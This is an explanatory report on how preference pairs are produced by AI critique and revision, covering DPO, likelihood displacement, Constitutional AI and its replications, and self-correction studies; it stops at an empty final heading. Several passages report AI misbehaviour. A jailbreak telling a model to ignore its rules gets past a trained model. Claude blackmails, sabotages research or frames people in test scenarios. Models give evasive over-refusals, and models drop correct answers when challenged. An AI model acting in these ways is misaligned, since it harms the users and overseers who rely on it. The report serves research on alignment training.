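# Preference pairs made by AI critique: how they are produced, how far they can be trusted, and how they fail

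## Preference pairs, and how a model learns from them

A language model gets most of its abilities from predicting the next word across a very large body of text, and then from imitating example answers. It doesn't learn from either stage which of two passable answers is better. Developers add that information later, often as preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked better (the chosen answer) and one marked worse (the rejected answer). Either people or a language model can mark the answers. A model does this by choosing between two answers, or by criticising an answer and rewriting it, in which case the rewrite normally counts as the better one.

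*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political offices change hands and a recent source is worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, so it is the chosen response in the pair and "Jacob Zuma" is the rejected one.

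A person set the mark here, but a model could do it instead. A stronger model, the teacher, could read both answers and pick the second. The model in training, the student, could grade two of its own attempts. The stored record would look the same in all three cases. AI feedback means labels, scores or critiques that come from a model instead of a person.

Preference pairs can also be made without comparing two answers directly. In *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, the student attempts each task several times and each attempt is scored. The developers pair each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest, which makes four pairs per task, and drop any pair with tied scores. This produced about 21,000 pairs.

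### From comparisons to scores

To learn from pairs, a training method needs a rule that ties the marks to something it can adjust. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

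$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *y_w* is the chosen answer (the winner), *y_l* is the rejected one (the loser), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The probability is 0.73 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher and 0.95 if it scores 3 points higher.

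Liu and colleagues stress that pairwise data can identify only differences in score, so scores of 1 and 0 are equivalent to scores of 101 and 100. Two terrible answers to the same prompt still make a valid pair, and the less terrible one is recorded as chosen. The basic model also assumes that all labellers share one scoring function, which is doubtful for people with different values and expertise.

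The older way of using pairs has two steps. First, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry, which means reducing −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)) for each pair. The resulting reward model can score answers that nobody has labelled. In the second step, the student writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the student towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the student close to the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the student, because the reward model's scores are only trustworthy for text similar to what it was trained on. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people label the pairs and RLAIF when a model does.

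This procedure takes a lot of memory and computation. PPO, the standard algorithm for the second step, keeps four models in memory at once: the student, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). The student also has to write new answers at every update.

### Direct preference optimisation

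*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train on the pairs without a separate reward model. The method, DPO, starts from the same goal of high reward with a penalty for drift from the reference model. That goal has an exact solution, in which the student's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

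Rafailov and colleagues then read the solution backwards. If the ideal student follows from the scores, the scores follow from the ideal student: an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of (student's probability ÷ reference model's probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that extra term would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the pair and two models:

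$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratio *d*(*y*) measures how far the student has moved from the reference model on one answer. Here π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability the student gives the whole answer, π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability the reference model gives it, and the logarithms are natural. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

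Suppose β is 0.1, a common setting, and partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The student is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, which multiplied by β gives a margin of 0.5. The logistic function turns this margin into a preference probability of about 0.62, so the loss, −log 0.62, is about 0.47. At the start of training, the student and the reference model were identical, so both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

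The next update raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of β × (1 − 0.62), or roughly 0.04. A pair that the student still ranks against its label gets a weight between 0.05 and 0.1. DPO therefore gives the most weight to the pairs that the student ranks against their labels, even when the labels are wrong.

Two things follow from the formula, and both matter a good deal for pairs made by critique.

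The label doesn't record why one answer was preferred. In the South African pair, the chosen answer names the right person, but it is also longer, hedged, and phrased as a full sentence. The student model can widen the margin by becoming more accurate about heads of state or by writing longer answers with more hedges, and the loss is the same either way. A critic model may have explained precisely what was wrong with "Jacob Zuma", but once a developer reduces that critique to a label, DPO can learn only from the differences between the two answers.

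The second consequence is that the loss can fall while the student becomes less likely to write the chosen answer. If the log-ratios are −1 and −6 instead of +2 and −3, the difference is still 5 and the loss is still 0.47, but the chosen answer is only 37% as likely as it was under the reference model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen answer's probability.

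Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and studied where the lost probability goes. They first used a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, but variants such as lower-case "yes" gained probability, so the shift did little harm. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The same thing happened in a realistic setting. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%.

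Their analysis attributes much of the problem to pairs whose two answers are too alike in the model's internal representation. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other work that reached a similar conclusion with different measures of similarity. It also explains that mathematics suffers because few answers to a problem are correct, so displaced probability can easily go to a wrong one. The problem with similar answers matters for critique and revision, because a revision that fixes only one fault is by design very similar to the original.

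Once the probability of a chosen answer starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. In the experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data continued to lose probability in each of the next three passes. Under a modified loss that pulls such answers back towards the reference model, the figure was 4.21%. These results come from one experimental setting, but noise is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

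A more common fix is to add a term that directly rewards the student for reproducing the chosen answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little decline in the probability of chosen answers with this term, but includes no run without it, so the term may not be the reason. Cho and colleagues calculate that at common settings the term pushes on the chosen answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does, which turns much of the training back into imitation. Razin and colleagues got better results on refusals by removing pairs with overly similar answers than by adding the term. The loss curve doesn't show whether chosen answers are becoming less likely, so it is worth at least logging their probability when training with DPO.

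### Whose answers the pair contains

Answers are on-policy if the current student produced them, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere, such as another model, a person or an old dataset. This distinction doesn't depend on who labels the answers, so either the student or a teacher can label both kinds.

On-policy pairs might be expected to work better, since they correct the student on text that it writes itself. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on several students in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They labelled both kinds of pair with the same preference model, so that only the origin of the answers varied. They then measured how often the trained student beat reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a model as judge and corrects for answer length.

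| Student | Before training (%) | After off-policy pairs (%) | After on-policy pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | 27.73 | 34.04 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.12 | 20.77 | 13.70 |
| Phi-2 | 5.81 | 5.97 | 4.21 |

On-policy pairs worked clearly better than off-policy pairs for Llama-3 and clearly worse for Zephyr, and they left Phi-2 with a lower score than it had before training. The order of training also mattered. Zephyr scored 33.28% after an off-policy round followed by an on-policy round, compared with 23.77% after two off-policy rounds. Sun and colleagues conclude that a student first needs varied answers and only later benefits from high-quality answers close to its own. A plausible explanation is that a weak student's two attempts are often both poor, so a preference between them teaches it little.

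Pairs made by critique don't fit neatly into the distinction between on-policy and off-policy data. When a student model rewrites its own answer after reading a critique, both answers are its own, but it might rarely produce the second from the prompt alone. If a teacher model does the rewriting, the rejected answer is on-policy and the chosen one is off-policy, so the two answers also differ in which model wrote them.

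### Why developers turned to AI labels

People began using models to label preference pairs mainly to save money. Liu and colleagues name the cost of large-scale human annotation as a chief limitation of RLHF, and a model can label tens of thousands of pairs without anyone recruiting and training annotators. A model can also work from written principles. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and judges answers against a short list of rules that people can read and edit, so human supervision consists largely of writing the rules.

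In Liu and colleagues' statistical description, the developer replaces the probability that a person would prefer an answer with the probability that a model would. The model's random mistakes are tolerable because they mostly make the score differences less clear, and more pairs can compensate. Consistent mistakes are worse because more pairs reinforce them. For example, if the model favours long answers, length becomes part of the score.

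All this assumes that a model can recognise a better answer more reliably than it can write one. Otherwise a student model would gain nothing from its own labels. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar point about people, noting that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For models, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Position* that self-improvement depends on good behaviour being easier to verify than to generate.

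The evidence that models can recognize a correct answer more easily than they can produce one is decent for facts and thinner elsewhere. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. After each pass, they tested whether a model could state the fact and whether it could tell a true version from a false one. Models of every family and size learned to recognize the facts before they could state them, and they retained recognition better when training moved on to other material. But when a fact was changed and training continued, the models stated the new answer while confirming both the new and the old one as correct. A judge model with this problem might accept both Zuma and Ramaphosa as South Africa's president. *The Future of Facts* also separates factual checking from computational checking,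 where a solution can be easier to verify than to find, and from what it calls aesthetic judgment, where no objective measure exists. Many preference labels belong to this last group because they concern tone, helpfulness or clarity.

The format of the judge's task also matters. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares three tasks on the same exam and mathematics questions: picking the right answer from a list, checking a single answer without a reference solution, and producing an answer. Picking from a list was by far the easiest. Checking a single answer was nearly as hard as producing one, and smaller models were worse at it. Judging a preference pair seems closer to picking from a list, although the pair, unlike a multiple-choice list, may not contain a right answer.

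*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) accepts that studies usually find verification easier than generation, but observes that those studies check answers against a given standard. It also cites an opposite result in software testing, where models were better at writing a test's expected outcome than at telling which expected outcomes were correct.

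## Making pairs by critique and revision

With critique and revision, neither a person nor a model has to compare the two answers in a pair. The revision is labeled as better on the assumption that rewriting improved the draft, and a developer can store thousands of these labels without checking any.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop sounding certain about things it can't know. An invented question about a houseplant can show the steps.

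1. Choose prompts that tend to bring out the fault. "The leaves on my houseplant are turning yellow. What should I do?" invites a guess, because it leaves out how much water the plant gets.
2. Sample a draft from the model: "Your plant is thirsty. Water it every day."
3. Draw a principle from the constitution, usually at random. For this purpose a principle has two halves. One asks for criticism ("Identify anything the answer treats as certain that the question doesn't settle") and the other asks for a matching rewrite ("Rewrite the answer so that it claims only what the question supports").
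4. Ask for a critique. The model now has the prompt, the draft and the request for criticism, and it writes: "The answer assumes the plant gets too little water. Too much water also turns leaves yellow, and daily watering would then make things worse."
5. Ask for a revision. With the critique and the second request added, the model writes: "Feel the soil first. If it is wet, let it dry out before you water again. If it is dry, water it well." The developer can go back to step 3 with this version in place of the draft, as often as seems useful.
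6. Filter. Cut debris such as an opening "Sure, here is a revised response", and drop the pair if the revision breaks off, dodges the question or merely repeats the draft.
7. Store the prompt with the revision as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one. The principle and the critique stay out of the record.

The revision is more careful than the draft, but it is also nearly three times as long, and DPO learns from both differences. (CLAIR, a later method, tries to limit this by asking the reviser for the smallest edit that fixes the fault.)

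The actual prompts for steps 4 and 5 are short. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critic receives one principle and the draft, and returns a rationale and a list of required changes. The reviser receives the prompt, the draft and the critique, and is told to use only the critique, keep the answer short and not mention the earlier version. Without the last instruction, a reviser might well apologise for a draft that the user never saw. The researchers trained a Mistral model to imitate the revised answers, without using the drafts. The method's inventors also left the drafts out of training.

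### Constitutional AI

Anthropic published the critique and revision procedure in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022). The researchers wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without any human labels saying which answers are harmful. Their earlier assistant, trained on human preferences, often answered sensitive questions with a canned "I can't answer that" because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. The new training used critique and revision only in its first stage, imitation learning, which was followed by reinforcement learning.

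For the imitation stage, Bai and colleagues started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it readily answered harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. People had written 42,496 of these and a model had written the rest. The model critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time using one of 16 principles picked at random. For example, when asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended a made-up app. It then criticised this answer as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and its revision advised against the idea for those reasons. The model sometimes wrote a critique when the prompt called for a revision, so they added worked examples of both to the prompt.

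They then trained a fresh pretrained model to reproduce the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to other prompts to keep it useful. The training data left out the drafts, so this stage did not teach the model that a revision was better than a draft. The stage was meant to give reinforcement learning a better starting point, since a model that already gives mostly harmless answers needs less trial and error.

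The preference labels came from a different procedure, in which the model from the imitation stage answered each harmful prompt twice. A separate feedback model, usually a plain pretrained one, was given both answers as options A and B, along with a principle from another set of 16. Under one of these principles, the better answer is the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities that the feedback model assigned to A and B became the label. Bai and colleagues didn't round them to 0 or 1 because that gave much worse results. They also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. It then gave almost all the probability to one option, and they had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60% to keep the trained model from becoming extreme.

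This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues added 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, all labeled by people, then trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against it. Both answers in each harmlessness pair were fresh samples from the same model and differed only because sampling is random, so no revision was ever compared with its own draft.

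Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models and picked the better of two replies at each turn, making about 18,000 comparisons. The model from the imitation stage was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than an assistant trained on human labels for both qualities, and it was less helpful than either. After reinforcement learning, it was more harmless than all of them and almost never gave evasive refusals. The comparison is a little unfair to the assistant trained on human labels, because the crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer a reasoned reply over an evasive one, while that assistant's labels were collected earlier, without that instruction. Bai and colleagues say the older labels probably rewarded evasion.

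With too much reinforcement learning, the model became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or it added a line such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, based on their own reading of the outputs.

### Pairing the revision with the draft

The pairs that open developers used in the following years mostly came from a model's choice too. *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions* (2024) describes the popular datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar as preferences between model answers, chosen by GPT-4. Storing the revision as chosen and the draft as rejected appears in *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (February 2024), which seems to be the earliest open version. It was published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and presents the method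 as a suggestion from Anthropic's paper, although Bai and colleagues had labelled pairs only by a choice between the answers. But DPO, which needs only pairs, had appeared in the meantime, and critique and revision produces a pair for every prompt.

Hugging Face used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with few safeguards, to write the drafts, critiques and revisions for about 42,600 of Anthropic's provocative prompts. It used half of the results as examples to imitate and half as preference pairs. It trained the plain pretrained Mistral-7B on them, so the drafts weren't strictly that model's own.

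The only safety test used ten harmful requests that weren't in the training data. The model trained by imitation and then DPO avoided undesirable output on all ten, as did the model trained by imitation alone. With a jailbreak, a text that tells the model to ignore its rules, both succeeded on five. A model trained without the constitutional data succeeded on five of the plain requests and on one with the jailbreak. So training on the revised answers helped a good deal. Pairing them with their drafts for DPO showed no added benefit, though ten requests are too few to detect a small one.

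Helpfulness didn't drop either. When Hugging Face mixed 15% of the constitutional data into the imitation training, the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge model grades from 1 to 10, rose from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face attributed the rise to the quality of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which wrote the revised answers. By imitating them, the new model would have learned some of that model's general ability as well as the principles.

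### The Llama 3-8B replication

A small model trained on its own revisions did worse. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, roughly a sixth of the size of Anthropic's model, and used DPO in place of reinforcement learning with a reward model. The model first learned to follow instructions from a public dataset, then criticised and revised its own answers to provocative questions, and then learned to imitate 10,000 of the final revisions. To make the preference pairs, the resulting model answered each question twice and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. Zhang discarded the 3% of pairs on which GPT-4o gave no clear choice and trained on about 5,000. Here too, each DPO pair consisted of two samples ranked by a judge, so the revisions affected the pairs only through the model that wrote the samples.

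On HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, a relative drop of 40.8%. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, or 9.8%. Most of that loss came in the second turn of the conversation, where the score dropped from about 5.3 to 4.3, while the first-turn score fell by only 0.2. One of Zhang's examples suggests how some helpfulness may have been lost. For a question about history's most effective bank robbers, GPT-4o preferred an answer that said it was unable to provide any information over one that discussed the seriousness of the crime.

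The final model also showed signs of collapse, which is degeneration caused by training on model-generated text. At the end of an answer, it got stuck in a loop of inviting further questions, thanking the user for using the chatbot, adding a smiley, wishing them a great day, and then starting over in slightly different words. Zhang traced this to the imitation stage, where many of the final revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. Zhang suggests that the model learned to repeat emojis and then began repeating whole sentences, and that a larger model would have distinguished this noise from the content.

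The explanation is plausible, but Zhang didn't test it by training on clean revisions. The scores cover only the start and end, so they don't show which stage caused the damage. The broader conclusion, that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, goes well beyond what a single run at one model size can show. Hugging Face had applied DPO to a 7-billion-parameter model and found no significant loss of helpfulness, although a better-trained model wrote its revisions.

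Zhang later tried the obvious remedy, cleaning the generated text, in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, the final report for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o-mini cleans the revisions before the model is trained to imitate them, and cleans both answers in every preference pair before GPT-4o judges them. GPT-4o-mini must reduce repeated sentences to one, remove emojis and stray non-English characters, and delete an unfinished final sentence. It may not add content, and it must keep any refusal at the same strength, because changing the refusal could flip the preference label.

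Training on the cleaned data was stable. Over one pass through 9,844 pairs, the share of pairs the student ranked as labeled rose from 32% to 68%. Chosen answers also became more likely on average, which is evidence against likelihood displacement. Their logged reward ended at 0.469 with β at 0.1, which means an average log-ratio of about +4.7.

All of this evidence comes from the training curves, which record how the model scores existing answers. A model with healthy curves can still get stuck repeating itself when it writes freely. Zhang wrote code to measure repetition, helpfulness and attack success but hadn't yet run it on the finished models, and there was no matching run on uncleaned data. The project gives good reason to clean the data as an easy precaution, but it doesn't establish whether cleaning prevents the collapse.

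### Thomson and Open Character Training

Two recent projects keep the constitution and drop the critique.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, adapted two open Qwen models for professional work. One aim was to change how the models answer questions on contested political and historical topics, so that their answers follow a document called the Public AI Constitution. The developers first edited the models' weights directly to suppress the unwanted behaviour. They then ran a stage they call Constitutional DPO, which uses pairs from two sources.

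Subject experts wrote the smaller set. They asked an early version of the model questions and corrected its answers using the constitution as a guide, making small edits where those were enough and rewriting answers whose conclusion or framing was wrong. After a check against the constitution, the expert's version became the chosen answer and the model's original became the rejected one. To get more pairs, the developers had three open models rewrite the base model's answers, also using the constitution as a guide. A judge model discarded rewrites that were outdated or vague, or that refused or deflected the question. Each remaining rewrite became a chosen answer, paired with the base model's original as the rejected one.

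Both sizes of model gained roughly 75 points out of 100 on a benchmark in which five judge models grade answers about geopolitical disputes. Average accuracy on 18 tests of general ability stayed within a point of its starting value, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points. These figures combine the effects of the weight edit and the preference training, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed. In a broader comparison in the same paper, with the models reasoning before they answer, the realigned large model scored 78.8 on adversarial safety tests, against 95.9 for the Qwen model it came from. The small model lost only 1.5 points.

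In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained models to adopt a persona, such as humorous, caring or malevolent. They call their method a variation on Constitutional AI, but it has no revision step. For each prompt, the chosen answer comes from a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, with the persona's constitution in its instructions, and the rejected answer comes from the student without the constitution. The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. After DPO, each student generated 12,000 reflections and conversations with itself in its new persona, and was then trained on them.

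To test whether the models had learned the persona, Maiya and colleagues told each one to adopt one of two traits without revealing its choice, and a judge model guessed the trait from the answer. They repeated this many times to rank about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three students' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so models from different companies had converged on much the same character. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher that had also written the chosen answers, so it was in effect comparing the students' answers with its own version of each trait. Every chosen answer came from the teacher and every rejected one from the student, so training on the pairs also taught the students the teacher's general way of writing.

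### What Anthropic has published about its current constitution

Anthropic said in May 2023 that it used a constitution at two points in training Claude, and that in the first, the model learned to criticise and revise its own responses. Anthropic replaced that constitution in January 2026 and said in its announcement that Claude uses the new one to produce several kinds of training data: material that helps it understand the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. All of this data can be used to train later models.

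A developer needs rankings of responses to make preference pairs, but the announcement doesn't say how Claude produces them, how many there are, or whether critique and revision are still used. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the page with the document itself, adds that the text has a crucial role in training and is written primarily for Claude.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's datasets in more detail. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They generated conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude wrote and polished the user's question, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view.

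Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test scenarios before this training and in about 1% after it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewrite, it still misbehaved in 19%. Most of the benefit came from revising the drafts, which is the clearest evidence so far that a revision can be much better training data than the draft it replaces. But the model learned only by imitating the rewritten answers, so the experiment doesn't show what pairing them with the drafts would have added.

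### Choices at each step

Anyone building such a dataset first has to decide where the two answers come from and what makes one count as better. The recipes with published details differ on both points.

| Recipe | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | One of two samples from the student | The other sample | A model's choice |
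| Hugging Face | Mistral-7B-Instruct's revision | Its draft | Assumed from the revision |
| Llama 3-8B replication (Zhang) | One of two samples from the student | The other sample | GPT-4o's choice |
| Thomson, expert pairs (Chen and colleagues) | An expert's correction | The model's original answer | Assumed, then checked against the constitution |
| Thomson, synthetic pairs (Chen and colleagues) | A rewrite by an open model | The base model's answer | Assumed, then filtered by a judge |
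| Open Character Training (Maiya and colleagues) | The teacher's answer, with the constitution | The student's answer, without it | Assumed from the instructions |

A student that criticises its own answers needs no second model, and both answers in the pair stay close to its usual style. But it also misses faults. Hugging Face shows a model finding nothing wrong with an answer that broke the principle, and recommends careful instructions, worked examples and clean-up afterwards, especially for small models. A stronger teacher should catch more, and Zhang suggests having one oversee a small student's revisions. The drawback is that the student picks up the teacher's style along with the corrections, as in Open Character Training.

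The critique may be optional. Bai and colleagues compared revisions that followed a critique with revisions the model wrote straight from the principle, and scored both with a reward model trained on human labels for harmlessness. Critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts, which suggests it worked mainly from the principle and the draft. If so, the instruction in *Beyond Preferences* to use only the critique is risky, because it passes the critic's mistakes on to the revision. The comparison concerned harmful content, which a model can usually remove without being told what is wrong. To fix a wrong step in a proof, the model probably needs a correct critique.

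Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on the revisions' harmlessness scores. They expected a larger set to produce more varied answers but didn't measure this. The wording does visibly affect the revisions. When Hugging Face changed two requests to make the reviser call out offensive questions sarcastically or turn down criminal plans humorously, the revisions took on a joking, cowboy-like voice.

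The form of a principle also depends on its use. A critic needs an instruction to look for a fault, a judge needs a question about which answer is better, and a persona can take first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Converting one form into another takes judgement. When Anthropic asked members of the public for principles, they tended to write rules such as "The AI should not do X". Staff had to reword these as "Choose the response that is more X", and acknowledged that the rewording was partly subjective.

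Principles can also come from law. *Statutory AI* (2026) starts from the same unmoderated answers and compares revisions based on legal norms with revisions based on constitutional principles. According to two judge models, the share of answers with harmful content fell by at least 42 percentage points with the constitutional principles and at least 52 with the legal norms. Among the answers that only one method repaired, the legal norms repaired 1.5 to 4.5 times as many as the constitutional principles, depending on the models involved.

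Anthropic has moved away from lists of standalone principles because it expects a model that is given reasons to handle unforeseen situations better. A long explanatory document can't be sampled at random like a list of principles, and Kutasov and colleagues instead gave the reviser the section that fitted the conversation. A random draw can pick a principle that doesn't fit. Bai and colleagues print a likely example, in which someone asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. By the fourth round, the critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though there are no children in the conversation, and the final revision no longer mentions that stealing is illegal. One of Anthropic's principles concerns suitability for children, and it was probably the one drawn.

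In the second round of the same example, the critique called the answer perfect, but the model rewrote it anyway, changing a handful of words. Across the whole dataset, harmlessness scores rose with every round and helpfulness scores fell, but when Bai and colleagues read the answers, they found that the first revision had usually removed most of the harm. For imitation, an unnecessary round wastes little more than computing time. For DPO, the developer has to choose the two versions in a pair carefully. Two successive late revisions are nearly identical, and Razin and colleagues linked such pairs to falling probabilities for chosen answers. The original draft and the last revision are further apart, but they also differ in everything else that changed along the way. Dropping any round in which the critic finds no fault would avoid some of the near-duplicates.

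Filters have to check content as well as form. Stray openings, repeated emojis and broken-off sentences are easy to detect, and the Llama replication suggests what can happen if they stay in. Vague answers are harder to catch because they rarely break a principle, so revision tends to make answers more evasive unless something counters this, as the judge did in Thomson. The sarcastic dataset from Hugging Face contains a worse failure. When asked whether morning or night is the better time to rob a convenience store, the model makes fun of the questioner, recommends night because fewer people are around, and then suggests finding a legal way to make money. A filter for emojis and stray openings would keep that answer as the chosen one.

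## Checking that the critique is right and the revision better

Rewriting often fails to improve a draft, and a faulty pair looks just like a sound one because the draft and the revision are both fluent. To find the faulty pairs, a developer has to check both the critique and what the reviser did with it.

### Four ways to get a wrong label

Suppose someone asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and who walked on it. The draft reads, "It landed on 20 July 1968. Armstrong and Aldrin walked on the surface while Collins stayed in orbit." The only error is the year, which should be 1969.

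| Failure | Critique | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The critic misses the fault | "The answer is too curt." | Adds a friendly opening and keeps 1968 |
| The critic invents a fault | "Collins walked on the Moon too." | Puts all three men on the surface |
| The reviser doesn't repair the fault | "The year is wrong." | Changes 1968 to 1970 |
| The reviser damages something else | "The year is wrong." | Corrects the year but leaves Aldrin in orbit instead of Collins |

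Only the invented fault clearly reverses the label, because it makes the revision worse than the draft. If the critic misses the wrong year or the reviser fails to fix it, both answers are still wrong, and the label rewards whatever else changed, such as the friendly opening. If the reviser corrects the year but swaps the astronauts, which answer is better depends on which mistake matters more.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, gives a rough idea of how revisions fail. Among answers that were wrong both before and after self-correction, 56.1% repeated the original answer and 28.1% gave a different wrong one. In another 9.8%, the review step identified the wrong problem.

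A model that repeats its answer may still have noticed the fault. *AhaPro* (2026) points out that a model may notice a conflict but fail to think of anything better, or may think of something better but not adopt it. It also cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning more successfully when told where the error was. A critique that quotes the faulty sentence is therefore more likely to lead to a successful revision than a general complaint.

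### Self-correction from 2023 to 2026

Most of the evidence on whether revisions improve answers comes from studies of self-correction, in which a model reconsiders its own answer without outside help. These studies use questions with known answers, so researchers can count the wrong answers a revision fixes and the right ones it makes wrong.

An early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), ten models answered classification questions and then had their answers challenged. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. GPT-4, one of the steadier models, still abandoned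 10% of its correct answers. The challenge "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered accuracy about three times as much as "Are you absolutely certain about that?" A prompt that asks a critic to list an answer's faults also implies that there are some.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu et al., 2024) reported that models' bias towards their own answers grew over rounds of self-refinement. If a developer lets the model decide when its answer is good enough, the scores it gives its own answers may therefore rise without a matching rise in quality.

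Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are better at catching their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures a "blind spot", meaning that a model fails to correct an error in its own text although it can correct the same error in someone else's, and found little or none in reasoning models. Other models also seem to have the ability to correct themselves but don't use it unprompted. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B scored 4.5% on the benchmark, but adding the word "Wait" raised its score to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with reasoning on. A developer using a non-reasoning model as critic might therefore do better to present the draft as someone else's work.

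*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that every model it tested had some ability to recover from planted errors, but all except the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

Planted errors test only whether a model can fix mistakes. For preference pairs, leaving correct answers alone matters just as much. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Tianzhu Zhang, 2026) measured both in 29 open-weight models, including several reasoning models. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Prompts and length limits differed between models, so the totals are more informative than comparisons between models.

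### How many labels come out wrong

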